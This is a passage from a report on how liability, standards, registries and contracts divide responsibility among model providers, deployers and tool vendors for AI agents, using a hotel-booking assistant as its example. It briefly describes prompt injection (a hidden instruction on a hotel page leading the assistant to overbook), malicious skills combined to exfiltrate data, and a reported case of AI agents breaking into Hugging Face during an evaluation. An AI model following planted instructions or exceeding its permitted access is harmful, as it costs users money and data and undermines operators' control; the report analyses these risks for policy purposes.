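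Some vendors should leave the market. Shavell's survey points out that courts may do well to set a standard that is too expensive for those who find care very costly, because the most dangerous of them then drop out. If the travel company can switch to a vendor that values a working system at 4 instead of 2, the new vendor can meet the standard of ln 9 and still gain 1.36 without any extra payment. But a volunteer who maintains a free tool can't raise its price to cover the cost of care. Liability might lead that person to withdraw the tool, even if many products depend on it and their developers would have paid for its upkeep.

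## How does the law now divide liability among these firms?

In both the European Union and the United States, more than one liability rule governs the firms behind an AI system. From 9 December 2026, EU law holds the maker of a defective product and the makers of its defective parts strictly liable, and software counts as a product. But this covers only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a traveller overcharged by the booking assistant has to rely on other law. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law and a few early rulings. In both places, the travel company is usually the easiest firm to sue.

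### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. Software now counts as a product, even if the customer uses it over the internet, and a firm that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without showing that anyone was careless.

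The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules covered those placed before that date, so neither covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". An assistant already on the market stays under the old rules unless the travel company substantially modifies it. An update that lets a hotel recommender also make payments might count as a substantial modification, because it changes the product's purpose and adds a hazard.

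EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. If a country misses that deadline, a traveller there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for work at all. It doesn't cover an invasion of privacy on its own or *pure economic loss*, which is a loss of money without any of the covered harms. A small hotel that loses income because of a false booking therefore has no claim under it.

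A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity, foreseeable misuse and the effects of connected products. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a disclaimer in the travel company's terms of service would not protect the company from liability for a defect.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, and so can win without explaining the inner workings of a language model.

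A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although individual countries may remove this defence. The defence would probably fail for prompt injection, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the weakness, not on whether anyone could have fixed it, and this weakness is well known. It remains unclear whether an assistant is defective just because it is vulnerable to an attack that nobody can fully prevent. A court might tolerate that risk in an assistant that only recommends hotels, but not in one that can delete files without asking.

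### Who answers for a defective component

The travel company is liable for the whole assistant, including any defective component that it built in or agreed to. A component can be software or a *related service*, meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The provider's model and the payment firm's tool both seem to qualify. The maker of either one is liable alongside the travel company if that component was defective and made the assistant defective.

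The search firm's liability is less clear. Under the European Union directive, information is not a product, so a false statement on a hotel's page would not by itself make anyone liable. But the directive lists live traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a related service, and a search service that supplies pages to the assistant looks similar. The search firm might be liable if its service passes on pages known to be malicious, though probably not for every error in the pages it finds.

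The result changes when travellers add their own tools, as OpenClaw's users do with skills. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands. If a traveller connects the assistant to an unknown MCP server, the travel company would probably not be liable for defects in that server, and the traveller would have to claim against the server's maker. The travel company could still be liable for its own design, for example if it gave every added tool access to stored card details.

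Unlike the travel company, a component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. A payment firm whose tool correctly carried out a request could blame the travel company for setting no spending limit. A model provider could make a similar argument about a customer that gave the model unnecessary permissions. This defence will therefore matter most when a developer has built a system in which one weak tool endangers the whole.

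### Joint liability, recourse and small suppliers

If several firms are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the traveller can collect full compensation from any one of them. An attacker's role does not reduce what the firms owe, but the traveller's own negligence, such as ignoring a security update, can. Contracts cannot limit the firms' liability to the traveller, though they can determine which firm pays in the end.

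A firm that has paid the traveller may seek *recourse*, or repayment from the other liable firms, under national law. Suppose a compromised tool destroys private files, and 1,000 travellers each spend €500 to recover them. A court holds the tool vendor 70% responsible and the travel company 30%. The travellers can collect the full €500,000 from the travel company, which can then claim €350,000 from the vendor. If the vendor has only €100,000, the travel company bears the remaining €250,000 as well as its own €150,000 share.

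A small software supplier can avoid even that claim if the travel company agrees in advance to waive recourse. The waiver is allowed if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it released the component, which in EU terms means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting related companies. The travel company would then bear the whole €500,000.

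The waiver does not bind the travellers, who can still sue the vendor directly. They have little reason to do so when the travel company is easier to find and more likely to be able to pay. The EU allows these waivers to support innovation by small software firms, and a travel company with enough bargaining power can refuse one. But when only the vendor can prevent a failure, a waiver removes much of its reason to take care.

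Volunteers have more protection, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the travel company builds such a tool into its assistant, the company is liable for the tool's defects and has no claim against the volunteer under the directive. Volunteers are therefore less likely to withdraw useful free tools for fear of liability, and the companies that profit from those tools have a reason to check them. A vendor that charges for open-source software does not get this exemption. Nor does one that takes users' personal data in return, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

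Marketplaces are liable only in limited cases. If a marketplace lets consumers make contracts with traders, and appears to supply the product itself or through a trader it controls, an injured person can ask it to identify a responsible firm. The marketplace is liable if it doesn't do so within a month. This rule could help people injured by an anonymous seller's product, but it probably wouldn't cover a marketplace that clearly acts as an intermediary for free add-ons.

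### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes duties that regulators enforce, but does not create a right to compensation. Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is the firm that puts it on the market, which for the booking assistant would be the travel company. The firm that trains the model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model".

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25* requires makers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to sign written agreements with the firms that supply them with models, tools, services or components. The suppliers must sign too. Each agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often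 far more complex than the roles the Act defines.

This duty would help firms see one another's work, but it has large gaps. An ordinary hotel-booking assistant is not high-risk, so the duty does not apply to it. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, although suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The duty also barely specifies how safe a tool has to be.

Article 25 also transfers the provider's duties to a firm that changes someone else's AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. But it owes none of this help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use, which it can do with one sentence in its terms.

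None of Article 25 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The regulation also added fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to sign written agreements.

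Article 53, by contrast, has applied to model providers since August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. It requires providers to give the firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), this information must include at least the items in Annex XII of the Act, and providers of openly licensed models are exempt. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

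Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, its usage rules and the technical means of integrating it, but not the results of safety tests. The travel company could therefore receive everything on the list and still not know how often planted instructions get past the model's training. If the company thinks a provider has broken the rules, it can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint may lead to an investigation, but the company will not recover its losses that way.

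These duties could still affect lawsuits. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will probably count as such safety requirements once they apply. A missing document under Article 53 is much less certain to trigger the presumption, because the duty there is to inform other firms.

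### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that it would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and, under some conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission judged that governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission listed it for withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme. The Commission published the formal notice on 6 October.

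The withdrawal matters most for losses outside the Product Liability Directive. A traveller who loses money because of a provider's carelessness now depends entirely on national law, which varies widely between countries. French law allows claims for almost any loss caused by fault. German law generally allows no negligence claim for pure economic loss unless the defendant broke a protective statute or had a special relationship with the victim.

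### California's enacted rule

No federal statute in the United States sets out how these firms share liability. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from using the defense that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm.

The law does not make these defendants automatically liable. According to AGORA's *California AB 316*, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that others were at fault. In an example from an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, a pedestrian suing the maker of an AI navigation system that accelerated would still have to show flaws in the system's design or testing.

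In the booking assistant example, the travel company therefore cannot blame the model's independent behaviour, but it can blame the provider for poor training. The provider can reply that the travel company gave the model too much power. AB 316 lets the firms dispute who was at fault but does not specify how a court should divide the loss. It may not cover a payment firm if that firm's tool contains no AI and the firm did not use any. That firm could perhaps still argue that an unforeseeable request from the assistant caused the harm.

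### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling on a firm that deploys a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although a page on the airline's site gave the correct rule. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

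The ruling rests on negligence, so a company that could show it took reasonable care might win a similar case. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal did not consider whether a software supplier should share the loss.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the supplier more directly. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which she said had contributed technology and staff to the product. In May 2025, a federal district court in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

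The court also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. American courts generally do not hold the supplier of a sound component liable just because someone else's finished product is dangerous. The supplier can be liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved in the integration.

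A provider that sells the same model to thousands of customers usually has no such role in each product. A court could more easily hold it liable for a defect in the model than for a travel company's bad design. The court in *Garcia* also decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was liable and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

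A supplier might also be liable as its customer's agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim against the company in July 2024, on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring decisions to it. This ruling, too, decided only whether the case could proceed. The theory fits a vendor that makes decisions for its customer better than one that only supplies a payment tool.

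### A federal bill and a pending lawsuit

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems, but it is only a bill. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and as of August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed its status as "introduced". It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

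The proposed AI LEAD Act would make an AI developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A firm that deploys someone else's system would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Otherwise, the firm could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*.

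This would shift liability upstream, whereas the EU directive keeps the maker of the finished product liable throughout. The travel company would stay in the case if a court classified it as the assistant's developer, but might not if the court classified it as a deployer of the provider's system, even where a simple price check by the company would have prevented the loss.

The bill would also restrict contracts more than the EU directive does, by making unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable between a developer and a deployer, as well as against consumers. A provider might then be unable to rely on a cap of one year's fees when the travel company sought repayment.

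California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the main pending test of a provider's liability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

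A ruling could show how much care a provider owes to outsiders. It may be less useful for judging the booking assistant, because OpenAI was running its own agents in its own test. No separate developer, like the travel company, was involved, so the court may never have to divide responsibility between a model's provider and the developer of a product built on it.

### The booking assistant in court

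Suppose a traveller approves a room for €600, but a hidden instruction on a hotel's page leads the assistant to book one for €3,000. The payment tool charges the card and the hotel refuses a refund, so the traveller loses €2,400.

In the EU, the Product Liability Directive does not cover the traveller's loss because it is purely economic. The traveller's most direct claim is against the travel company for breach of contract, and the traveller mainly has to show that the assistant charged more than the agreed price. The traveller can also ask the card issuer for a refund, arguing that nobody authorised a €3,000 payment, but that would be harder if the traveller had given the assistant general permission to pay. Suing the provider or the payment firm means relying on national fault law, with the differences described above.

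In California, the traveller would again start with the travel company or the card issuer. Federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. AB 316 would stop the travel company from blaming the assistant's autonomy. The *economic loss rule* could hinder a claim against the provider, because under it product liability and most negligence claims do not cover purely financial losses. The travel company's terms may also require private arbitration.

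Now suppose an attacker uses a weakness in one of the tools to destroy the traveller's private photographs, and recovering them costs €500. The EU directive covers this loss. The traveller can sue the travel company and must show that the assistant was less safe than the public may expect and that this caused the damage. To hold the tool vendor liable as well, the traveller must show that the tool was defective and made the assistant defective. To hold the provider liable, the traveller must show the same about the model, so the provider owes nothing if the model played no part in the attack.

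The Californian claim is much less certain. The traveller could try strict product liability, but a court would have to accept that the assistant is a product and that the photographs are property. Under Californian law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The traveller could instead claim negligence, but would have to show that a particular firm failed to take reasonable care.

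If the assistant leaks passport details, the person affected would claim under privacy law. Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people claim compensation from a firm that caused them damage by violating the regulation. If several firms are responsible, each is liable for the full amount, and a firm that pays it can recover the others' shares. California lets consumers claim set sums, roughly $100 to $800 each, when certain businesses fail to keep reasonable security and intruders steal unencrypted passport numbers.

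| Loss | Main claim in the EU | Main claim in California |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharge | Contract claim against the travel company, or a refund from the card issuer | The same |
| Destroyed private files | Strict liability of the travel company and the makers of defective components | Negligence, or product liability if the court extends it to software and data |
| Leaked passport details | GDPR claim against the firms responsible | State privacy claim against a business with poor security |

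Whether the travel company can recover the overcharge depends mainly on the contracts. It can claim from the provider or the payment firm only if that firm broke its promises, and a cap may limit the amount. When several firms are liable in negligence in California, each can owe the victim's entire economic loss, but only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. A firm that pays more than its share can generally recover the excess from the others in proportion to fault, unless their contract says otherwise.

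### Strict liability, negligence and the missing vendor

The EU directive is the closest of these rules to strict liability, but it makes firms liable only for harm caused by defects. Deciding how much safety the public may expect can involve some of the same questions as deciding how careful a firm should have been, but the travel company cannot escape liability by showing that it did its best. California's test of risks and benefits is even closer to negligence, since a court has to ask whether a safer design was worth its cost.

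| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Closest economic rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Enacted, for products from 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for defects |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Enacted and applying | Regulatory duty, no damages |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Enacted, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Regulatory duty, no damages |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Negligence with easier proof |
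| California's AB 316 | Enacted and in force | Neither, since it only removes a defence |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Decided, not binding on other courts | Negligence |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled after an early ruling | Claims of both kinds |
| AI LEAD Act | Proposed | A mixture of both |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Pending | Undecided |

Concentrating liability on the travel company makes economic sense for errors it could have caught. The law is weaker where only the tool vendor can prevent the failure. In the EU, a commercial vendor is strictly liable for damage the directive covers, but in practice it pays only if a traveller sues it or the travel company seeks recourse. If the loss is purely financial, the vendor may owe the traveller nothing in either jurisdiction, and a contract may cap what it owes the travel company.

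The AI Act does not fill this gap, because its duties for tool suppliers apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect. For ordinary systems, the Act requires the provider to inform the travel company but does not set a minimum level of safety. If regulators later set a low minimum for developers alone, they would risk the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues describe.

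## Can standards, registries and contracts do what liability cannot?

Even where liability rules apply, a tool vendor may owe a traveller nothing, or be unable to pay. Standards, registries and contracts could fill part of this gap by making firms take more care before anything goes wrong. If safety depends on the weakest link, these measures need to set a shared minimum and give each firm some confidence that the others meet it. If it depends on total effort, they need to get someone to pay the firm that can do the work most cheaply.

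### Agreeing on a minimum

In the weakest-link example without harm to outsiders, a published effort standard of ln 2 could steer the three firms to the best of their many equilibria. But a voluntary standard can't raise effort further, because the vendor would lose by doing more, so the system would work at most half the time, compared with 78% at the optimum.

The main shared standard is MCP, which Anthropic donated in December 2025 to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. Its eight top-tier members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Stack reported that each had paid $350,000, or $2.8 million in total, for influence over the new foundation's direction and budget. By October 2026 it had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Anthropic's competitors now share the cost of a standard they all use, which eases one free-riding problem.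 But membership is weak evidence of how secure the members' own tools are.

The MCP standard has become stricter. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, explains that MCP launched in 2024 with no rules for checking who was calling a tool. In March 2025, it gained a framework based on OAuth, a common system for giving a program limited access without sharing the user's password. A revision that June made it harder for a malicious server to obtain credentials meant for another service.

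Many tool vendors have not adopted OAuth, which the MCP specification leaves optional. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% did not use OAuth. Even if all 226 untested servers used it, about 59% of the total would not. Some of these servers may offer only public information and need no login, but Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. A slow certification process would struggle to keep up, because 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round of measurements had disappeared three days later.

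Official standards are at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury describes an AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the US standards agency, which took comments in March and April 2026. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to counter them, with comments open until 18 December. Shared definitions make it easier to write contracts and standards, but they don't set a minimum level of care. The first official MCP certification, which the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched in September, tests people's understanding of the protocol and its security but does not certify the tools they build.

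### Finding out who meets it

A registry could give the travel company some confidence in a vendor it has never dealt with. The official MCP Registry, still in preview, checks that whoever publishes a tool controls the account or web domain in the tool's name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, it leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and the marketplaces that list the tools. Under its *moderation policy*, maintainers remove malware but not tools with security vulnerabilities, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". This division of work makes sense if somebody does the scanning, but one good scan would be enough for everyone, so each organisation can hope that another will pay for it.

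Registries differ widely even in the basic upkeep of their listings. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected data on 67,057 servers in mid-2025. When a tool's owner deletes an account, an attacker may be able to claim the old name and take over the listing. The study found 111 listings open to this attack on one registry, mcp.so, and only one on another, Pulse MCP. The registries differ in size, but mcp.so also had a much higher share of dead links (6.75% against 0.14%). Pulse MCP's results suggest that registries can largely avoid listings open to takeover.

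Skill marketplaces began scanning their listings after researchers reported malicious skills, according to *Context Matters* (2026). *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that ClawHub now combines two malware scanners with five checks by a language model. Another marketplace, SkillsMP, publishes no evaluation data.

Scanners also raise false alarms, which *Context Matters* suggests may account for many of the skills flagged as malicious. Suppose 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 180 malicious skills and 490 harmless ones. The marketplace could remove all 670, which would punish many careful vendors, or review each one by hand.

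Each marketplace scans only its own catalogue, so a vendor rejected by one can try another. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) proposes that a neutral organisation run a common marketplace with shared criteria. It adds that checking skills one at a time would not show whether they are safe together. For example, an attacker could steal data by combining a skill that reads private files with one that sends messages.

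A tool can also change after it passes a check. Docker, which runs a catalogue of MCP tools, ties each release it builds to an exact version of the source code, so the vendor can't silently swap in something else. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that vendors publish a signed statement, which an application would verify before connecting. The signature shows who vouched for the tool, but its value depends on how well that organisation checks tools. Under the proposal, each application's operator would decide which signers to trust.

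Contracts can go further, because a *security clause* can require particular precautions and an *audit clause* can let the customer inspect them. Separate audits are wasteful, however. If 100 customers each spent $10,000 to inspect the same vendor, they would spend $1 million in total, while one thorough audit for all of them might cost $50,000. A shared standard makes a single audit more useful, since every customer wants to know whether the vendor meets it. But if the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

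A contract can also require a *component inventory*, a list of the software and models inside a product, with their versions. An inventory lets the travel company quickly see whether a newly discovered flaw affects it, but doesn't prevent flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require software inventories for many products, although vendors will not have to publish them.

Firms have less reason to report their own incidents. Suppose a report would cost a vendor $30,000 in lost business and save 20 other firms $5,000 each, or $100,000 in total. The vendor will keep quiet unless a contract or law requires it to report. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends telling affected parties, the government and the public. Its practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test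 highly capable agents. The document also defines an incident as an action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so a planted instruction that hijacked the booking assistant would not count.

### Paying the vendor to do more

Better information doesn't change what the vendor has at stake. But under weakest link, the provider and the developer can easily afford to pay the vendor to raise its safety effort from ln 2 to the optimum of ln 4.5. A payment of 0.5 would more than cover the vendor's loss of about 0.26 and leave all three better off.

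But each would prefer the other to pay. If the provider refused, the developer would still benefit from paying the vendor about 0.19 to raise its effort to ln 4, and the provider would match that level for its own benefit. The provider would then gain 1.11 without paying the vendor, compared with 1.16 from the full deal before subtracting its share of the payment. The developer's position is similar, so each would contribute at most 0.05 to the full deal.

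The system works 75% of the time, close to the optimum, if one of them gives in and invests ln 4, but at most half the time if both hold out.

Agreement is harder when a vendor has many customers. Suppose a $40,000 repair is worth $1,000 to each of 100 travel companies. None would pay for it alone. They could each promise $400 on condition that all 100 sign, but then a single refusal would stop the repair. If 50 signatures at $800 each were enough, every company would hope that 50 others signed.

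Developers and tool vendors often don't negotiate. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP's Open-World Vision* explains that MCP lets applications and tools connect with no earlier relationship. This makes it easy to add a tool, but a developer that pastes in a web address has no opportunity to offer more money for better security. A customer that did pay for extra care would also have trouble checking that the vendor had taken it.

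### Why firms prefer to stay out of a joint scheme

Economists have designed payment schemes to overcome these problems. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) describes one in which every firm proposes how much each firm should invest and what prices they should pay one another. The scheme adopts the average investment proposal and penalises firms whose proposals differ. In equilibrium the proposals match, and every firm invests the amount that is best for the group. Firms that benefit from others' work pay for it, and their payments exactly cover the rewards to the firms that do the work.

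The weakness of such a scheme is that a firm can stay out and still benefit from the safety its members provide. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* shows that no system of payments can always produce the best level of effort, get firms to join voluntarily and run without outside money.

The three-firm example shows why. The table gives each firm's payoff if it stays out while the other two do what is best for themselves as a pair. The calculations are new and assume that the firms reach the best available equilibrium.

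| | Total effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Provider stays out | 8.75 | 4.73 |
| Developer stays out | 5.50 | 3.11 |
| Vendor stays out | 1.88 | 0.31 |
| Sum of these payoffs | 16.13 | 8.15 |
| Most that all three can share if they cooperate | 14.11 | 7.98 |

To join willingly, each firm must get at least as much as it would by staying out. Under total effort, the three firms together would need 16.13 but can produce only 14.11. The developer, for instance, would get 5.50 by staying out, because the provider would then pay the vendor to do the work. Under weakest link, the shortfall is much smaller, because a firm that stays out still has to match the others' effort to benefit from it.

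Some groups can meet all three conditions. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* gives an example with identical firms and a formula that approximates the weakest-link rule. A budget-balanced scheme works for at most two firms when the approximation is loose, but it can work for nine when the approximation is closer. In the paper's simulations of total effort, firms were more willing to take part when they depended less on one another, but then there was also less free riding to correct.

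### How a few firms can bring in the rest

Persuading every firm to invest in safety may be unnecessary. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, study *tipping*, in which investment by a few firms makes it worthwhile for the rest to invest too. Their main example is airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but not bags transferred from other airlines. Screening is worth less to an airline if a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen.

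In one example with three airlines, an explosion costs an airline 1,000. Screening costs 85 each for Airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for Airline 3, which poses the greatest risk to its partners. If nobody else screens, screening is worth only 63 to Airline 1 or Airline 2, so neither does it. Once Airline 3 screens, screening is worth at least 90 to each of the other two, so both begin.

| | Expected cost when nobody screens | Cost when all three screen |
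|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 | 433 | 85 |
| Airline 2 | 433 | 85 |
| Airline 3 | 352 | 200 |

Airline 3 would lose 38 by screening if the others did not follow, so a payment of slightly more than 38 would persuade it to go first. If it could foresee that the others would follow, it would need no payment. Heal and Kunreuther show that, under their assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade. It consists of the firms that put their partners at the greatest risk. For AI tools, a few widely used vendors might therefore matter more than hundreds of obscure ones.

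Tipping works only if one firm's care makes care more worthwhile for others, as it does under weakest link. Under total effort or best shot, each firm's investment gives the others a reason to do less. Heal and Kunreuther also find that tipping requires a second failure to do less extra damage than the first. An airline can lose a plane only once, and a travel company whose customers have all left after one leak has little more to lose from another. But if every leak cost the company a further $100,000, securing one tool would be worth the same however careless the other vendors were, so their improvement would not give that tool's vendor any more reason to invest.

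The basic model treats attacks as chance events. If attackers look for careless firms instead, each firm that invests makes the others more likely targets, which makes tipping easier. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) also lets a firm's own security block some of the harm from its partners. A developer that isolates its tools has this kind of protection, so it has a reason to invest even if its vendors never improve.

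MCP tools show little sign of tipping so far. The largest AI companies back the standard, but in July 2026 most of the servers Padilla tested still lacked OAuth. Joining a foundation is much cheaper than securing a product, so membership growth is weak evidence that firms are investing more.

### Platforms as gatekeepers

A large platform can cut a careless vendor off from customers, even though nobody can stop that vendor from benefiting from other firms' safety work. According to *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, payment schemes can meet all three conditions when organisers can exclude those who don't take part.

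Exclusion can also work without payments. In the weakest-link example, the vendor still gains 0.05 from taking part at an effort of ln 4.5 (about 1.50) and would get nothing if the platform excluded it. It would therefore accept that effort as a condition of access, and the system would work 78% of the time. The platform could not ask for much more, because the vendor would leave if the minimum rose above about 1.59.

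Companies already sell gateways that control access to tools centrally. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) describes a Microsoft gateway that requires login, limits traffic and keeps records without changes to the tools behind it. Cloudflare offers a similar portal where administrators choose which tools employees' agents can reach. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency both recommend central controls over relying on each server. A gateway can also raise an alarm when a vendor changes a tool's description. These sources describe features but don't measure how many attacks the gateways stop. An intruder who took over a gateway might reach every tool behind it.

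A platform can also use security as an excuse to exclude competitors. Suppose it sells its own payment tool and charges other vendors $50,000 for a security review. A rival that earns $40,000 a year through the platform would leave, no matter how safe its product is. The platform might also reject a rival for a flaw that it tolerates in its own tool. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because a platform sometimes has good reasons to keep the details of a vulnerability secret.

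Published criteria that also apply to the platform's own tools, and appeals to an outside reviewer, would make such abuse easier to spot. A neutral marketplace like the one *Scan Before You Install* proposes would have no products of its own to favour, but somebody would have to fund it. If the largest platforms paid, they might expect influence in return, as they do at the Agentic AI Foundation. Joint control would make it harder for one large company to shut out another, but it would do less to protect a small vendor that can't afford to take part.

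### When a subsidy would work better

A government could pay the vendor directly. In the weakest-link example, a payment of just over 0.26 would be enough, on condition that the vendor reaches ln 4.5. The provider and the developer would then match the vendor's level for their own benefit, so nobody would have to persuade them to join a scheme. But taxpayers would cover a cost that those two firms could easily afford.

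Under total effort, the developer stops at ln 6, although the group would do best at ln 18. The developer would choose ln 18 if a government paid two-thirds of all its safety costs, but this subsidy would cost 1.93, more than the 1.33 that the provider and the vendor would gain. Most of the money would pay for work the developer would have done anyway. A payment of about 0.43, made only if the developer reached ln 18, would achieve the same result for less than a quarter of the cost, but the government would have to be able to verify the developer's effort.

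Subsidies suit volunteers who maintain free tools, since a strict condition of access might make them give up. A marketplace has to exclude criminals who upload malicious skills, because subsidies would not stop them.

The results of a subsidy are easier to check when it pays for something public. Padilla open-sourced the software used to test the MCP servers, so any vendor can run the same tests. Funding to maintain such software would help vendors that cannot afford a private security review, though each vendor would still have to fix the flaws it found.
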